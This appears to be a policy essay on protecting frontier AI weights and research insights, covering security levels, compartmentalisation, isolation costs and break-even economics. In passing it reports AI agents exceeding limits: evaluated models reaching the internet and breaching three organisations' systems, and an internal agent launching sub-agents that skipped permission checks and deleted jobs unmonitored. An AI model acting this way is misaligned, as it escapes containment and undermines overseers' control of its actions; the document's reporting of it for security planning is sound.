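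Automated researchers do not change jobs, attend conferences or take laptops home. A developer can also run separate copies of a model in separate compartments and delete their working notes when a task ends. These differences could make ISL5 more practical. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that its ban on working across top compartments especially hampers AI research, because researchers often need to combine insights from several fields. Copies of a model make it easier to staff each compartment, but a person or a model still has to combine the results.

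A research agent with wide access can undo this separation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal coding assistants and research systems might reveal compartmented information to staff not authorised to see it. A capable research agent could also help an employee steal a year's discoveries by picking out the most important documents and explaining them in a page, work the employee would have to do alone with a conventional archive. Training the next model on internal research records creates a similar risk, so ISL2 calls for controls on it. ISL4 also bans AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems.

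Automated research also makes records more valuable, because a developer can log every experiment an AI system runs, whereas a human researcher may never write down why an approach failed. RAND's experts considered it valuable to know what doesn't work, since it saves a rival from repeating the mistakes. Developers can't simply delete these logs, because they need them to check whether AI researchers are behaving as intended. The volume of output offers some protection. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a thief with only a small sample of that might find nothing useful. But a thief with a large sample could use a capable model to search it.

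### Using the model on its owner's computers

An intruder who gains access to the model where it already runs may not need to steal the weights or the research records, because the intruder can also use the owner's chips, tools and data. The main limit on what a thief can do with a stolen file is the lack of these resources.

Even a small share of the owner's computing power could be enough for a serious attack. Chan and colleagues' central estimate is that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers once AI systems match human experts, though they allow for a tenfold error in either direction. An intruder using one per cent of OpenAI's computing power could then run the equivalent of 200,000, while a thief with 1,000 H100s of its own could run about 8,000. In the growth equation, one per cent of the owner's chips supports research at only 3 per cent of the owner's pace,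 so the intruder would not catch up in AI. But it could set its automated researchers to work on weapons or on breaking into computer systems.

Leaked know-how can help people use a model without authorisation, even if they don't steal its weights. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that in April 2026 a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also guessed where to find the model, using information about Anthropic's practices from an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training startup. It reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.

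Bloomberg reported that the group still had access, but according to Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Anthropic says it has revoked that access. A developer can stop unauthorised use once it knows about it, but it cannot recall weights or make a rival forget an insight. Until the developer revokes access, an intruder can collect the model's answers, which are so much smaller than the model that limits on outgoing data give little protection. The developer has to control who can use the model, record what they ask it to do and account for the chips that each job uses.

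### Isolation for weights and discoveries

Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring isolated environments for automated research systems. Isolation would protect sensitive research outputs as well as the weights, and it would contain AI systems that tried to escape human control. It would also prevent much unauthorised use if outsiders could not reach the model.

Keeping discoveries inside a secure boundary is more practical for automated research than for human research, since AI systems can make and test discoveries entirely inside it. But the research would be useless if nothing ever left. The developer eventually has to take out a finished model, test results, or at least instructions for its next decision, and any of these could reveal a discovery.

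Slowing the outgoing connection makes weights harder to steal but does not protect discoveries. At 10 kilobytes a second, transferring 2 terabytes of weights would take more than six years, while transferring a discovery described in one kilobyte would take a tenth of a second. People can also memorize that much. To protect discoveries, the developer would have to check the content of outgoing data, which is slower and more error-prone than limiting its size.

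Isolation can also fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that reached the internet during tests in outside evaluation environments and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could write the rules for controls of this kind badly, or use them to slow research at every company except one it favoured.

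### Reasons for weaker protection

Strict protection of insights interferes with research more than protection of weights does, because most researchers can work without copying the weights but not without discussing ideas. If the rules slow the owner's research by 20 per cent, its software improves 3.8-fold in a year instead of 5.1-fold when *r* is 0.75, and 7.7-fold instead of 16-fold when *r* is 1.5. Compounding therefore increases the loss from delay as well as the value of the insights.

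The slowdown can still be worthwhile for a developer that mainly wants to protect its lead. In the earlier example, the thief has a fifth of the chips and has stolen the weights once. If the rules completely stop a leak that would have reached the thief three months late, the owner is 2.2 or 4.0 times ahead after a year, instead of 1.4 or 2.4. If the leak continues anyway, the owner has slowed its research without protecting its lead. RAND does not claim that even ISL5 would stop every leak.

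Secrecy also affects safety work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that governments and developers may need to restrict the publication of high-risk algorithmic secrets, but it can be hard to separate these from safety findings. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, as an example of how valuable a stolen insight could be. They say it can dramatically improve both the usability and the alignment of a language model. A company that had kept it secret would have denied rivals both a commercial advantage and a way to make their models behave better.

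Some people want much more openness. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the AI 2027 scenario, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan includes forcing AI companies to be more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. Sharing research would let more outsiders find mistakes in it. It would also help anyone running a secret project, so such a plan would depend on limiting what people could do with the shared methods.

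Employees also take insights with them when they leave. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies are increasingly suing competitors and former staff over trade secrets. A lawsuit may deter an employee from taking documents to a domestic rival, but it is much less useful against a foreign state. Companies also cannot easily replace everyone who might pose a risk. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at AI companies, and that many other researchers would struggle to get a security clearance.

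Many secrets lose their value without leaking. In *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?*, Brown (2026) argues that costly know-how from one generation of machine learning may be much less useful for the next. Brown's example is a dispute between CreateAI, a former developer of autonomous trucks, and Bot Auto, which CreateAI's former chief executive founded. CreateAI's claimed secrets include methods for labelling the road data used in training. Rivals may also discover an insight independently or infer it from a product, as they could with reasoning models.

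Automated research could shorten this period further. If several companies have models that search for improvements in similar ways, they may find the same ones within weeks of each other. Strong protection would then add little to the time a company keeps any single discovery to itself, though it could still matter for a company that was well ahead.

### A graded rule

These objections are reasons not to protect every insight as strongly as the weights, but some insights may still need that level of protection. A developer could decide which ones do by estimating how much time each would save a rival and how easily someone could copy it. The estimate of time saved should count only the time until the rival would probably find the insight anyway.

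The growth equation can roughly convert an improvement into research time saved. At a steady growth rate of 2 a year, an insight that makes software 10 per cent better saves the owner about 17 days of research. One that doubles the software level saves about four months, and a tenfold improvement saves about 14 months. A thief with a fifth of the chips would save two months, 14 months and almost four years respectively. Automated researchers could help with the estimates by testing a system with and without each new technique, although results from a small test may not hold for a large model.

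| Time the insight would save a rival | Large or complicated, such as a training pipeline | Short enough to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Days or weeks | ISL2 | ISL2, or publication if it helps safety |
| Several months | ISL3, with storage alongside the weights | ISL3, with very few people informed |
| A year or more | The level that matches the weights' security | ISL4 or ISL5 while outsiders cannot infer it |

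A large training pipeline resembles model weights in that a thief has to move a lot of data and a developer can keep most of it in one place, so the strongest security measures are more likely to work for it. For an idea that fits into two sentences, limiting who knows it probably matters more than protecting the file that contains it. Once a product reveals the idea or a competitor publishes it, the developer should lower the level of protection, since further secrecy would slow only its own staff.

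If automated research produces many small insights, grading each one separately can underprotect them as a group. Twenty improvements of 10 per cent each, if they all work together, make software 6.7 times as good, yet each would qualify only for ISL2. The developer therefore also has to limit how many insights any one person or research agent can collect. An agent that can search the whole archive should get the level of protection that the archive as a whole needs, even if no single document would justify it.

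## What the strongest protection costs and how long it takes

Google and Anthropic both recommend roughly SL4 for a model that can fully automate AI research, and the SL5 Task Force is drafting a standard for the level above. At least two leading developers are still well below SL4.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the White House's National Security Council and has looked into both companies' defences, told the newspaper that neither is fully at SL3. She called that level "well below what you need to protect against a highly capable nation-state actor".

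Anthropic objects that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report. The objection makes the exact rating less certain, since outsiders can't see how well a company enforces its own rules. It matters less for the main conclusion, because Anthropic had already conceded most of it in its August 2026 risk report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of that document, the company's current protections target criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several software flaws nobody else knows about. Anthropic says no leading developer can stop those attackers yet. RAND's SL3 covers threats from employees with access, so a company that leaves out sophisticated insiders could well fall just below it.

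Anthropic lists ten controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, two-person approval for access to weights, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. It withholds caveats on six of the ten from the public version and does not identify which six, so outsiders cannot tell how complete the controls are.

Anthropic also expects protecting its weights to get harder. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. AI is improving faster than defences are. As companies block distillation and check their customers more carefully, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. If AI lets attackers do more with the same budget, a company has to keep adding protection to stay at SL3.

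AI agents inside the company are a further risk. The blogger describes how an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered none of these agents, and the company found out only because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. In *Security*, a talk about the SL5 Task Force's work, Thiergart (2025) argued that companies must treat AI systems as a new kind of insider threat. Thiergart thinks strong containment can gain time, though no design could hold a superhuman system indefinitely.

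### Breaches without a confirmed theft

No confirmed theft of weights was known as of December 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report*. Faisal's account of the December 2026 reviews warns of theft but mentions no actual case. But some breaches have come fairly close to valuable models or secrets. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Rao (2026) reported in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that participants in a bug-hunting programme used Claude to break into ChatGPT in September 2026.

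Anthropic's risk report describes a breach that the company discovered in April 2026, possibly the one Bloomberg reported that month. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip, which a more careful intruder might not have prompted.

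The public record of thefts is least informative about the kind that matters most for research-automating models. A thief that used a stolen model only for internal research would have no reason to release anything that resembled it. Some companies have still taken comfort from the lack of visible thefts. The Washington Times (2024) reported a second-hand story from Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, in which a security official at an AI laboratory was unconcerned about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the laboratory's own.

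### What SL4 and SL5 would demand

Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that, according to Rosen, stronger security would require companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information.

Isolation stops attackers from reaching the weights over the internet, but it also stops the company's own staff, cloud services and customers from doing so. Engineers have to work from approved rooms and bring in every software update through a checkpoint. Thiergart considers it an open question whether a company could keep serving a model to customers at SL5, although RAND's version would allow it.

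Companies need to control their suppliers because a tampered chip or program may already be inside the isolated network when they switch it on. Every extra component must be checked, so Thiergart wants companies to simplify their systems radically. Governments usually protect secret projects by buying from trusted domestic suppliers and hiring citizens with security clearances. Thiergart doesn't think AI companies have time to do either. Much of their hardware and many of their engineers come from abroad, including some engineers they couldn't replace. They would instead need controls that limit the damage a compromised part or employee could do.

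Protecting model weights also depends on how data centres are built. According to a 2025 study covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, today's top AI data centres are vulnerable both to theft of models and to relatively cheap attacks that could disable a site for months, and so, probably, are sites still under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project. Harris, a co-author of the study, warned that companies could end up with dozens of sites they "can't" retrofit to the necessary standard. If that is right, a company partly decides how well it can protect a future model when it approves the plans for a data centre, possibly years before it trains the model.

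### Money and years

None of these experts estimates the price of SL4 or SL5. The closest figure is RAND's estimate that an SL5 attacker might spend up to $1 billion on one operation, but defending against that attack could cost more or less. SL5 is especially hard to price because companies would have to invent parts of it. Thiergart's list of unsolved problems includes how to monitor AI insiders and what a much simpler set of training software would look like.

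In May 2025 Thiergart said the Task Force, then about 40 people from across the industry, was trying to give American laboratories the option of SL5 within three years, and ideally sooner. Thiergart thought the infrastructure work needed to happen in one to two years. These are goals set by people who want the work done quickly, so they are better read as the shortest plausible times than as forecasts. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team thought the problem could be solved but companies were not on course to solve it.

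The pace so far offers a rough check. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. A year and a half later, the reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, an advance of about one level. At that pace, they would reach SL4 in mid-2028 and SL5 at the end of 2029.

This extrapolation compares two ratings from different people, neither based on a full internal inspection. The steps also get larger, since by RAND's definitions the attacker's budget rises tenfold between SL3 and SL4 and a hundredfold between SL4 and SL5. On the other hand, companies could spend far more than they have so far, and a model that can do AI research could probably also do much of the security engineering. The model's help would be limited, though, because the company would have to use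 the model before it had finished protecting it.

### Lost research speed

Mehta notes that stronger security could slow the development of better models. Thiergart expects that dividing information into strict compartments, as secret government programmes do, would cause a "prohibitive" loss of productivity. Thiergart also thinks few leading engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre in the desert. These are judgements about how researchers would react, and neither source measures the slowdown.

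The growth equation gives an estimate of one part of the loss. Suppose a company has a model that can fully automate research but runs it only in hardened data centres, which contain half of the company's research chips. With λ at 0.75, the research runs at 59 per cent of full speed, so after a year the company has made about seven months' worth of progress. If the hardened sites contain only a fifth of the chips, it has made 3.6 months' worth, and if they contain three quarters, almost ten. These figures hold for any value of *r*, because the company follows the same path at a slower pace.

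The loss would be smaller if the remaining chips could run experiments that neither needed the protected model nor revealed anything important, and larger if staff inside the hardened sites also worked more slowly. Much of the loss from SL5 depends on how many chips are in suitable buildings when the model is ready, and a company that starts preparing late will have few.

Some of the other drawbacks should shrink as AI takes over research. Rules against sharing ideas do less harm when people contribute fewer of the ideas, and a company that keeps a model internal loses no sales by isolating it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was already using an unreleased model heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation and had no plans to release it. SL5 might therefore be less of a burden for a research-automating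 model than for a hacking or biology model of similar ability that the company wanted to sell. This is a reason to start with research models, though it is unrelated to compounding.

### Why companies spend too little

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, sees a mismatch between how AI companies talk about risk and what they spend on security. She told the Financial Times that the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

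A company has good commercial reasons to protect its weights, but most of the harm from a theft could fall on other people. If a thief uses a stolen model to attack hospitals or develop a pathogen, the victims may not be the company's customers or shareholders. An undetected theft may not damage the company's reputation. The theft of a released model also costs its owner limited sales, because the best free models were only about three months behind the best public ones in December 2026. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore buy less security than the public would want.

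Competition makes this worse. A company that slows its research by a quarter falls three months further behind an equally fast rival every year. The company is certain to lose this time, but the theft it prevents might never have happened. It also benefits less if its rivals' weights remain easy to steal, and Thiergart thought in 2025 that some leading laboratories were at a much lower security level than the rest.

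Companies also have a reason to wait for others to develop SL5, because much of the work would benefit everyone. Once one company has worked out how to run a large training job on an isolated network, others can copy the design without paying for the failed attempts. A joint effort such as the Task Force spreads the cost, but each company still has to build its own sites and accept its own delays.

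*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that AI companies were recruiting from American intelligence agencies, and Anthropic says it is investing heavily to close the gap. But these recruits no longer have their former agency's current intelligence, and hiring them does not make a rival slow down.

### What governments could supply

Rosen wants the American government to give AI companies classified threat assessments and expertise. Companies know little about the best state attacks, so without this help they may spend heavily on the wrong defences. Thiergart also suggests that intelligence agencies test companies' defences by attacking them, since a commercial testing firm can't easily imitate a state's tools or patience.

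Governments could also help with vetting. Thiergart considers the existing American clearance process too slow for the industry and wants a new one that would also work for foreign engineers. It would need a middle way between excluding a large share of the best researchers and trusting people whom a foreign state might pressure through their families.

None of this changes a company's incentives. To do that, Thiergart proposes rewards for companies that reach a certain security level, such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules. These would appeal to companies that are short of power and building land, and they could take effect before a new data centre's design is final. Neuberger prefers a requirement, which would deal more directly with the fear of falling behind because every domestic competitor would bear the same burden. A requirement would not bind foreign developers,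 but strong security also slows foreign rivals that depend on theft, which makes up for some of the speed domestic companies lose.

A requirement for SL5 could not take effect immediately, because no company can meet it. A government could set a date for SL4 first and require new data centres to be suitable for SL5 from the start.

### When the work has to begin

Several people close to the field think full research automation could come soon, though forecasts vary. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI takes over research at the leading company during 2027. Thiergart thought in May 2025 that human-level AI might be less than two years away. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it might imminently meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration, which is an easier test than replacing its whole staff. By Anthropic's figures, AI led under 1 per cent of research in February and 26 per cent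 in August. An S-shaped curve through those figures passes 90 per cent in early 2027, but two points are very little to base a curve on, and the last few tasks may take much longer than the rest.

The table shows the latest date on which a company could start building SL5 and have it ready in time.

| Full research automation arrives | If SL5 takes one year | If it takes two years | If it takes three years |
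|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | Mid-2026 | Mid-2025 | Mid-2024 |
| End of 2028 | End of 2027 | End of 2026 | End of 2025 |
| End of 2030 | End of 2029 | End of 2028 | End of 2027 |

If AI research is automated in mid-2027, a project started now would finish too late, whichever estimate of the building time is right. If automation comes at the end of 2028, a two-year project would have to begin now. Only someone who expects automation around 2030 or later can comfortably wait, and not for long if the work takes three years. The Task Force already has a draft standard and Anthropic began its security research projects in April 2026, so the remaining work may take somewhat less time than the full project.

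SL4 is a nearer target. If the companies keep gaining a security level every 18 months, they will reach SL4 in mid-2028. That is about a year too late if AI research is automated in mid-2027, but a few months early if it is automated at the end of 2028. A company that develops a model capable of this before reaching SL4 would have to leave it idle, run it on whatever hardened chips it has, or accept a higher risk of theft.

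The Task Force aims to make SL5 *available*, which separates the decision to prepare for it from the decision to impose it. A company can build isolated sites and choose trustworthy suppliers years in advance, which mainly costs money, and impose the rules that slow its researchers only when a model requires them. It can withdraw most employees' access within days, but it cannot rebuild a data centre or replace its chips that quickly. It therefore has to start the slow work while it is still unsure when its models will automate research and whether the gains will compound.

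## How much to spend when compounding is uncertain

A company that starts building strict security before it knows whether research gains compound is taking a risk. It can still compare the price of that security with the harm it expects to avoid, and work out how likely compounding must be to justify the spending.

### The break-even probability

Let *q* be the probability that a thief's gains compound. A theft causes a loss of L_c if they compound and L_f if they fade. Strict security lowers the probability of theft by *d* and costs *C*, which includes lost research time as well as money. Losses and costs are in the same unit, such as billions of dollars. Strict security pays if

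d × (q × L_c + (1 − q) × L_f) > C

The part in brackets is the average loss from a theft. Solving for *q* gives the break-even probability:

q = (C/d − L_f) / (L_c − L_f)

*C*/*d* is the cost of preventing one theft. If *C* is 5 and *d* is 0.25, that cost is 20. If a fading theft causes a loss of 10 and a compounding one a loss of 100, the break-even *q* is (20 − 10)/(100 − 10), or about 11 per cent. These numbers only illustrate the rule, since nobody has a reliable estimate of the losses.

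| Cut in the probability of theft (*d*) | Price of preventing one theft | Break-even *q* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percentage points | 125 | None is high enough |
| 10 | 50 | 44% |
| 25 | 20 | 11% |
| 50 | 10 | 0% |

If strict security cuts the risk of theft by only 4 percentage points, preventing a theft costs more than a compounding theft would, so the security isn't worth buying even if compounding is certain. If it cuts the risk by 50 points, it at least breaks even, however unlikely compounding is. A company may therefore gain more from testing whether its defences work than from refining its estimate of *r*.

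Forum users' views imply values of *d* that span most of the table. Under the LessWrong commenter's standard for secure weights, a leading state would have a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success. If the state would otherwise succeed half the time, *d* is 0.3 to 0.4. Jbash, who doubts that such security is possible, would presumably put *d* near zero.

Estimates of *r* are only a partial guide to *q*, because the thief also needs enough chips and time for the gains to compound. Forethought put the chance that software feedback alone could sustain acceleration at about 50 per cent. If only one likely thief in five has enough chips, *q* is 10 per cent, just below the break-even value in the example.

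The answer also depends on whose losses count. A company that bears a tenth of the harm but pays the full cost of strict security would not buy it at any value of *q*. The company would lose only 10 even from a compounding theft, so a 25-point cut in the risk would reduce its expected loss by 2.5.

The same rule applies to models that are dangerous for other reasons. With a *q* of 20 per cent, the average loss from stealing the research model is 28, which exceeds the price of 20. A loss of 25 from stealing a model that can design pathogens would also exceed it. Reserving strict security for research models makes sense only if the loss from stealing any other model is below the price. But the price can differ between models, and is probably lower for a research model that its developer keeps internal.

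### Three developers with the same model

Better security at one developer achieves less if a thief can get an equally good model elsewhere. Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and each faces an independent 50 per cent chance of theft. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. If one developer cuts its own risk to 10 per cent, the overall chance falls only to 77.5 per cent. If all three do so, it falls to about 27 per cent.

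The table applies the break-even rule to each developer in turn. Strict security costs each of them 5, the losses are 10 and 100 as before, and the first theft causes all the harm.

| Developers already using strict security | Chance of at least one theft | After one more joins | Break-even *q* for joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 77.5% | 44% |
| One | 77.5% | 59.5% | 20% |
| Two | 59.5% | 27.1% | 6% |

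If all three developers act together, the break-even *q* is about 17 per cent. Joint adoption is therefore worthwhile if *q* is 30 per cent, but the first developer to move would spend more than its step alone is worth. This supports the field-wide adoption that Google asks for, but also makes it hard to achieve, because each developer would rather join after the others. If only one developer has such a model, cutting its risk from 50 to 10 per cent cuts the overall risk by the full 40 points, so its break-even *q* is 3 per cent.

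Assuming that theft risks are independent across developers may overstate the benefit of one developer improving its security first. If a single determined thief needs only one copy, it can turn to the easiest target, and one developer's improvement achieves almost nothing. But if several states want their own copies, a second or third theft adds harm, and the developer that improves its security first prevents some of that harm.

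*Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) studies a related problem by simulating ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. The simulation starts with 50 criminal groups, 5,000 potential victims and 200 insurers. When potential victims choose the security spending that maximises their own expected benefit, they do worse than when a rule makes everyone spend at least 2 per cent of their resources on security in each round. For comparison, real organisations spend about 1 per cent a year.

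The victims in the simulation make no mistakes, so Hastings and Sethumadhavan attribute the poor result to a lack of coordination. They call it evidence that security is a weakest-link game, in which the least protected participants largely determine how well everyone does. Mandatory insurance made almost no difference. Their figure of 2 per cent is no guide to what AI companies should spend, because ransomware groups attack many victims for money, while a state may need only one model. But the simulation does support setting a common minimum rather than advising each company to calculate more carefully.

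### Delay can compound too

So far *C* has been the same whether or not research compounds. That is unrealistic if much of the cost is lost research time, because a delay puts a developer further behind when research compounds. At the growth rates used throughout, a developer one month ahead of an identical one initially has software about 1.2 times as good. A year later, a one-month lead means software 1.4 times as good if *r* is 1.5, but only 1.1 times as good if *r* is 0.75.

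The rule therefore needs two costs, C_c if gains compound and C_f if they fade. Strict security pays if

q × (d × L_c − C_c) + (1 − q) × (d × L_f − C_f) > 0

In the example, *d* is 0.25 and C_f is 5. The break-even *q* is 11 per cent if C_c is also 5, 14 per cent if it is 10, and 33 per cent if it is 20. Once C_c reaches 25, strict security is never worthwhile, because the delay does as much harm as the thefts that strict security prevents. An argument that compounding makes theft terrible is therefore incomplete unless it also accounts for how compounding changes the harm from delay.

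The size of C_c depends on what harm the delay does and to whom. Delay postpones useful discoveries, such as medical treatments. It also risks losing to a rival, which many people in the field consider the greater harm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the reasoning behind racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. Each side scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0, though only the order of these scores matters.

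In that game, a company's payoff drops from 2 to 0 if it slows down for security while its rival races. Requiring the same security of every company removes most of this loss, so field-wide adoption lowers *C* in the break-even rule as well as raising *d*.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the game as a description of AI development. They argue that racing raises catastrophic risks for the winner too, and that each side can influence whether the other races. If they are right, companies overestimate how much they lose by falling behind. Some of the delay might even help, if the company uses it for testing. But security slows all work, including the work of safety researchers who can't get into the isolated building.

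### The Gordon-Loeb model

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) presents a standard economic model of how much a company should spend on protecting information. The expected loss is the loss a breach would cause multiplied by the probability that someone attacks and the probability that the attack succeeds. Spending on security lowers the probability that an attack succeeds, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The company should stop when the last dollar lowers the expected loss by a dollar.

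Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of curves relating spending to the probability of a breach, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss without the extra spending. In many cases it is much less. For one simple curve in the first family, the maximum is 25 per cent.

They also found that the most vulnerable information is not always the most worth protecting. In one example from the second family, with an attack-weighted loss of $400,000, the company should spend nothing if attacks succeed less than about 10 per cent of the time or more than about 70 per cent. Above the upper limit, a modest budget barely lowers the risk. jbash takes a similar view of defending weights against states. But the upper limit depends on the size of the loss. By the same formula, a loss ten times as large raises it to about 97 per cent.

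The 37 per cent figure does not always hold, although Krutilla et al. (2021) call the model foundational for research on the costs and benefits of reducing cyber risks. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a curve that meets all the original conditions but makes it best to spend almost 50 per cent of the expected loss. Dropping one technical condition about the curve's smoothness raises the limit to almost 100 per cent. In the extreme case, each dollar helps nearly as much as the one before until the risk is gone, so the company has little reason to stop early.

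Strict weight security also has to be bought in large pieces, because half an isolated data centre protects nothing. The model assumes instead that a company can buy any amount and that the first dollar already helps. In the running example, if the chance of theft without strict security is 50 per cent and *q* is 15 per cent, the expected loss is 11.75 and the 37 per cent rule would cap spending at 4.3. Strict security costs 5, which is above the cap, but it is worth buying because it saves 5.9.

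Several other assumptions fail when the loss could be catastrophic. Gordon and Loeb say they do not intend their model to cover national assets or catastrophic losses. They assume the company is risk-neutral, so a certain loss of $1 million is as bad as a one in a thousand chance of losing $1 billion. They consider this unrealistic for very large losses, and a risk-averse decision-maker should spend more. The model covers a single period, so it leaves out first-mover advantages and therefore the difference between fading and compounding gains. It also treats the probability of an attack as fixed, although a state is more likely to attack a more valuable AI model. Finally, it includes only the company's own loss.

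Pindyck and Wang start from society's losses and estimate how large a tax on consumption people would accept to limit the size of a catastrophic shock. The equivalent for model weights would be to estimate what the public would give up to rule out the worst thefts.

The stopping rule in the Gordon-Loeb model is still useful for deciding what to buy. Suppose the strict package, which costs 5 and cuts the risk by 25 points, has two parts. Limits on outgoing data and staff access cost 1 and cut the risk by 15 points, while isolated sites cost 4 and cut it by another 10. The limits cost 6.7 per theft prevented, which is less than the loss from a fading theft, so they are worth buying whatever *q* is. The isolated sites cost 40 per theft prevented, so they are worth buying only if *q* is at least 33 per cent. Assessing the package only as a whole, with its break-even value of 11 per cent, would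 miss this difference.

A company should therefore calculate a break-even *q* for each measure it can buy separately, but it can't do this for measures that work only in combination.

### Whether to wait for evidence

A company that finds *q* too uncertain might prefer to wait until it can see whether research is compounding. Economists have studied the value of waiting since at least *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which analyzes whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows what preserving it would be worth. The owner can develop preserved land later but cannot restore developed land.

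Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. The owner chooses at the start, learns the true values at the beginning of the second period, and can then choose again if the land is still wild. A planner who ignores this second choice compares only the average values. Doing so undervalues preservation by what economists call the option value:

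option value = average of (the better choice in each case) − the better of (the average values)

For example, suppose the land will be worth 6 next year if developed, and either 0 or 10, with equal probability, if preserved. Developing it now also brings in 1 this year. A planner who compares only next year's averages, 5 for preservation and 6 for development, develops now for a total of 7. A planner who waits can preserve the land if it turns out to be worth 10 and develop it otherwise, for an average of 8. The option value is 8 − 6, or 2. As Fisher shows, option value is never negative, and it does not depend on risk aversion.

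*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) separates this value of learning from the net value of preserving the land when the owner will learn. The decision depends on the net value, which is only 1 in the example because waiting gives up this year's income.

A company can release secret weights later, but it cannot make stolen weights secret again. This favours strong protection even before it is clear whether the gains from automated research will compound. But a company that has built an isolated data centre cannot recover all the money if the gains fade, which favours waiting. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* describes the same conflict in pollution policy, where both the damage and the spending to prevent it are hard to reverse.

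*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives an example in which a government can spend $2 billion now to stop a pollutant, or decide in ten years, when it will know whether each ton does $10 or $30 of damage a year. Waiting is better by $87 million if 2 per cent of the pollutant disappears naturally each year, but acting now is better by $162 million if only 1 per cent does. The longer the damage lasts, the weaker the case for waiting. A theft of model weights is like a pollutant that decays if the thief's gain fades, but if the gain compounds, it is like a pollutant that multiplies, which is worse than anything in Pindyck's example.

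But more uncertainty does not by itself favour acting early. When Pindyck widens the possible damage from $10 or $30 a ton to $0 or $40, the average stays the same but the advantage of waiting rises to $506 million. A government that waits avoids spending it would regret if the damage turns out to be low, and it can still act in year ten if the damage turns out to be high. A company can use this reasoning only if it can still protect its model once the evidence arrives.

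The running example shows how much this condition matters. Suppose the evidence arrives halfway through the period in which a theft would matter, and half of the avoidable risk falls before that date. If the company could install strict security overnight, it could wait for the evidence and buy only if gains compound. Buying at once would then be better than waiting only if *q* was above 17 per cent. Between 11 and 17 per cent, strict security would be worth buying, but waiting would be better.

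If building takes as long as the second half of the period, a company that waits gets no protection, and the threshold for starting now falls back to 11 per cent. SL5 could take one to three years to build, and a developer might need more than a year to recognise compounding if *r* is close to 1. The option to wait is therefore probably worth little for new data centres, but it is worth much more for rules about who may use the model, which a company can introduce in days.

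Waiting also has to bring information. The OECD lists the opportunity to learn as a necessary condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. A company that does not measure how its research speed depends on staff, chips and AI learns little by waiting, and it risks theft in the meantime.

### Expected value, regret and staged spending

The break-even rule maximises expected value, which requires an estimate of *q*. People who think nobody can estimate *q* sometimes prefer minimax regret. A decision-maker using minimax regret works out how much worse each choice could turn out, at most, than the best choice in hindsight, and picks the choice for which that amount is smallest.

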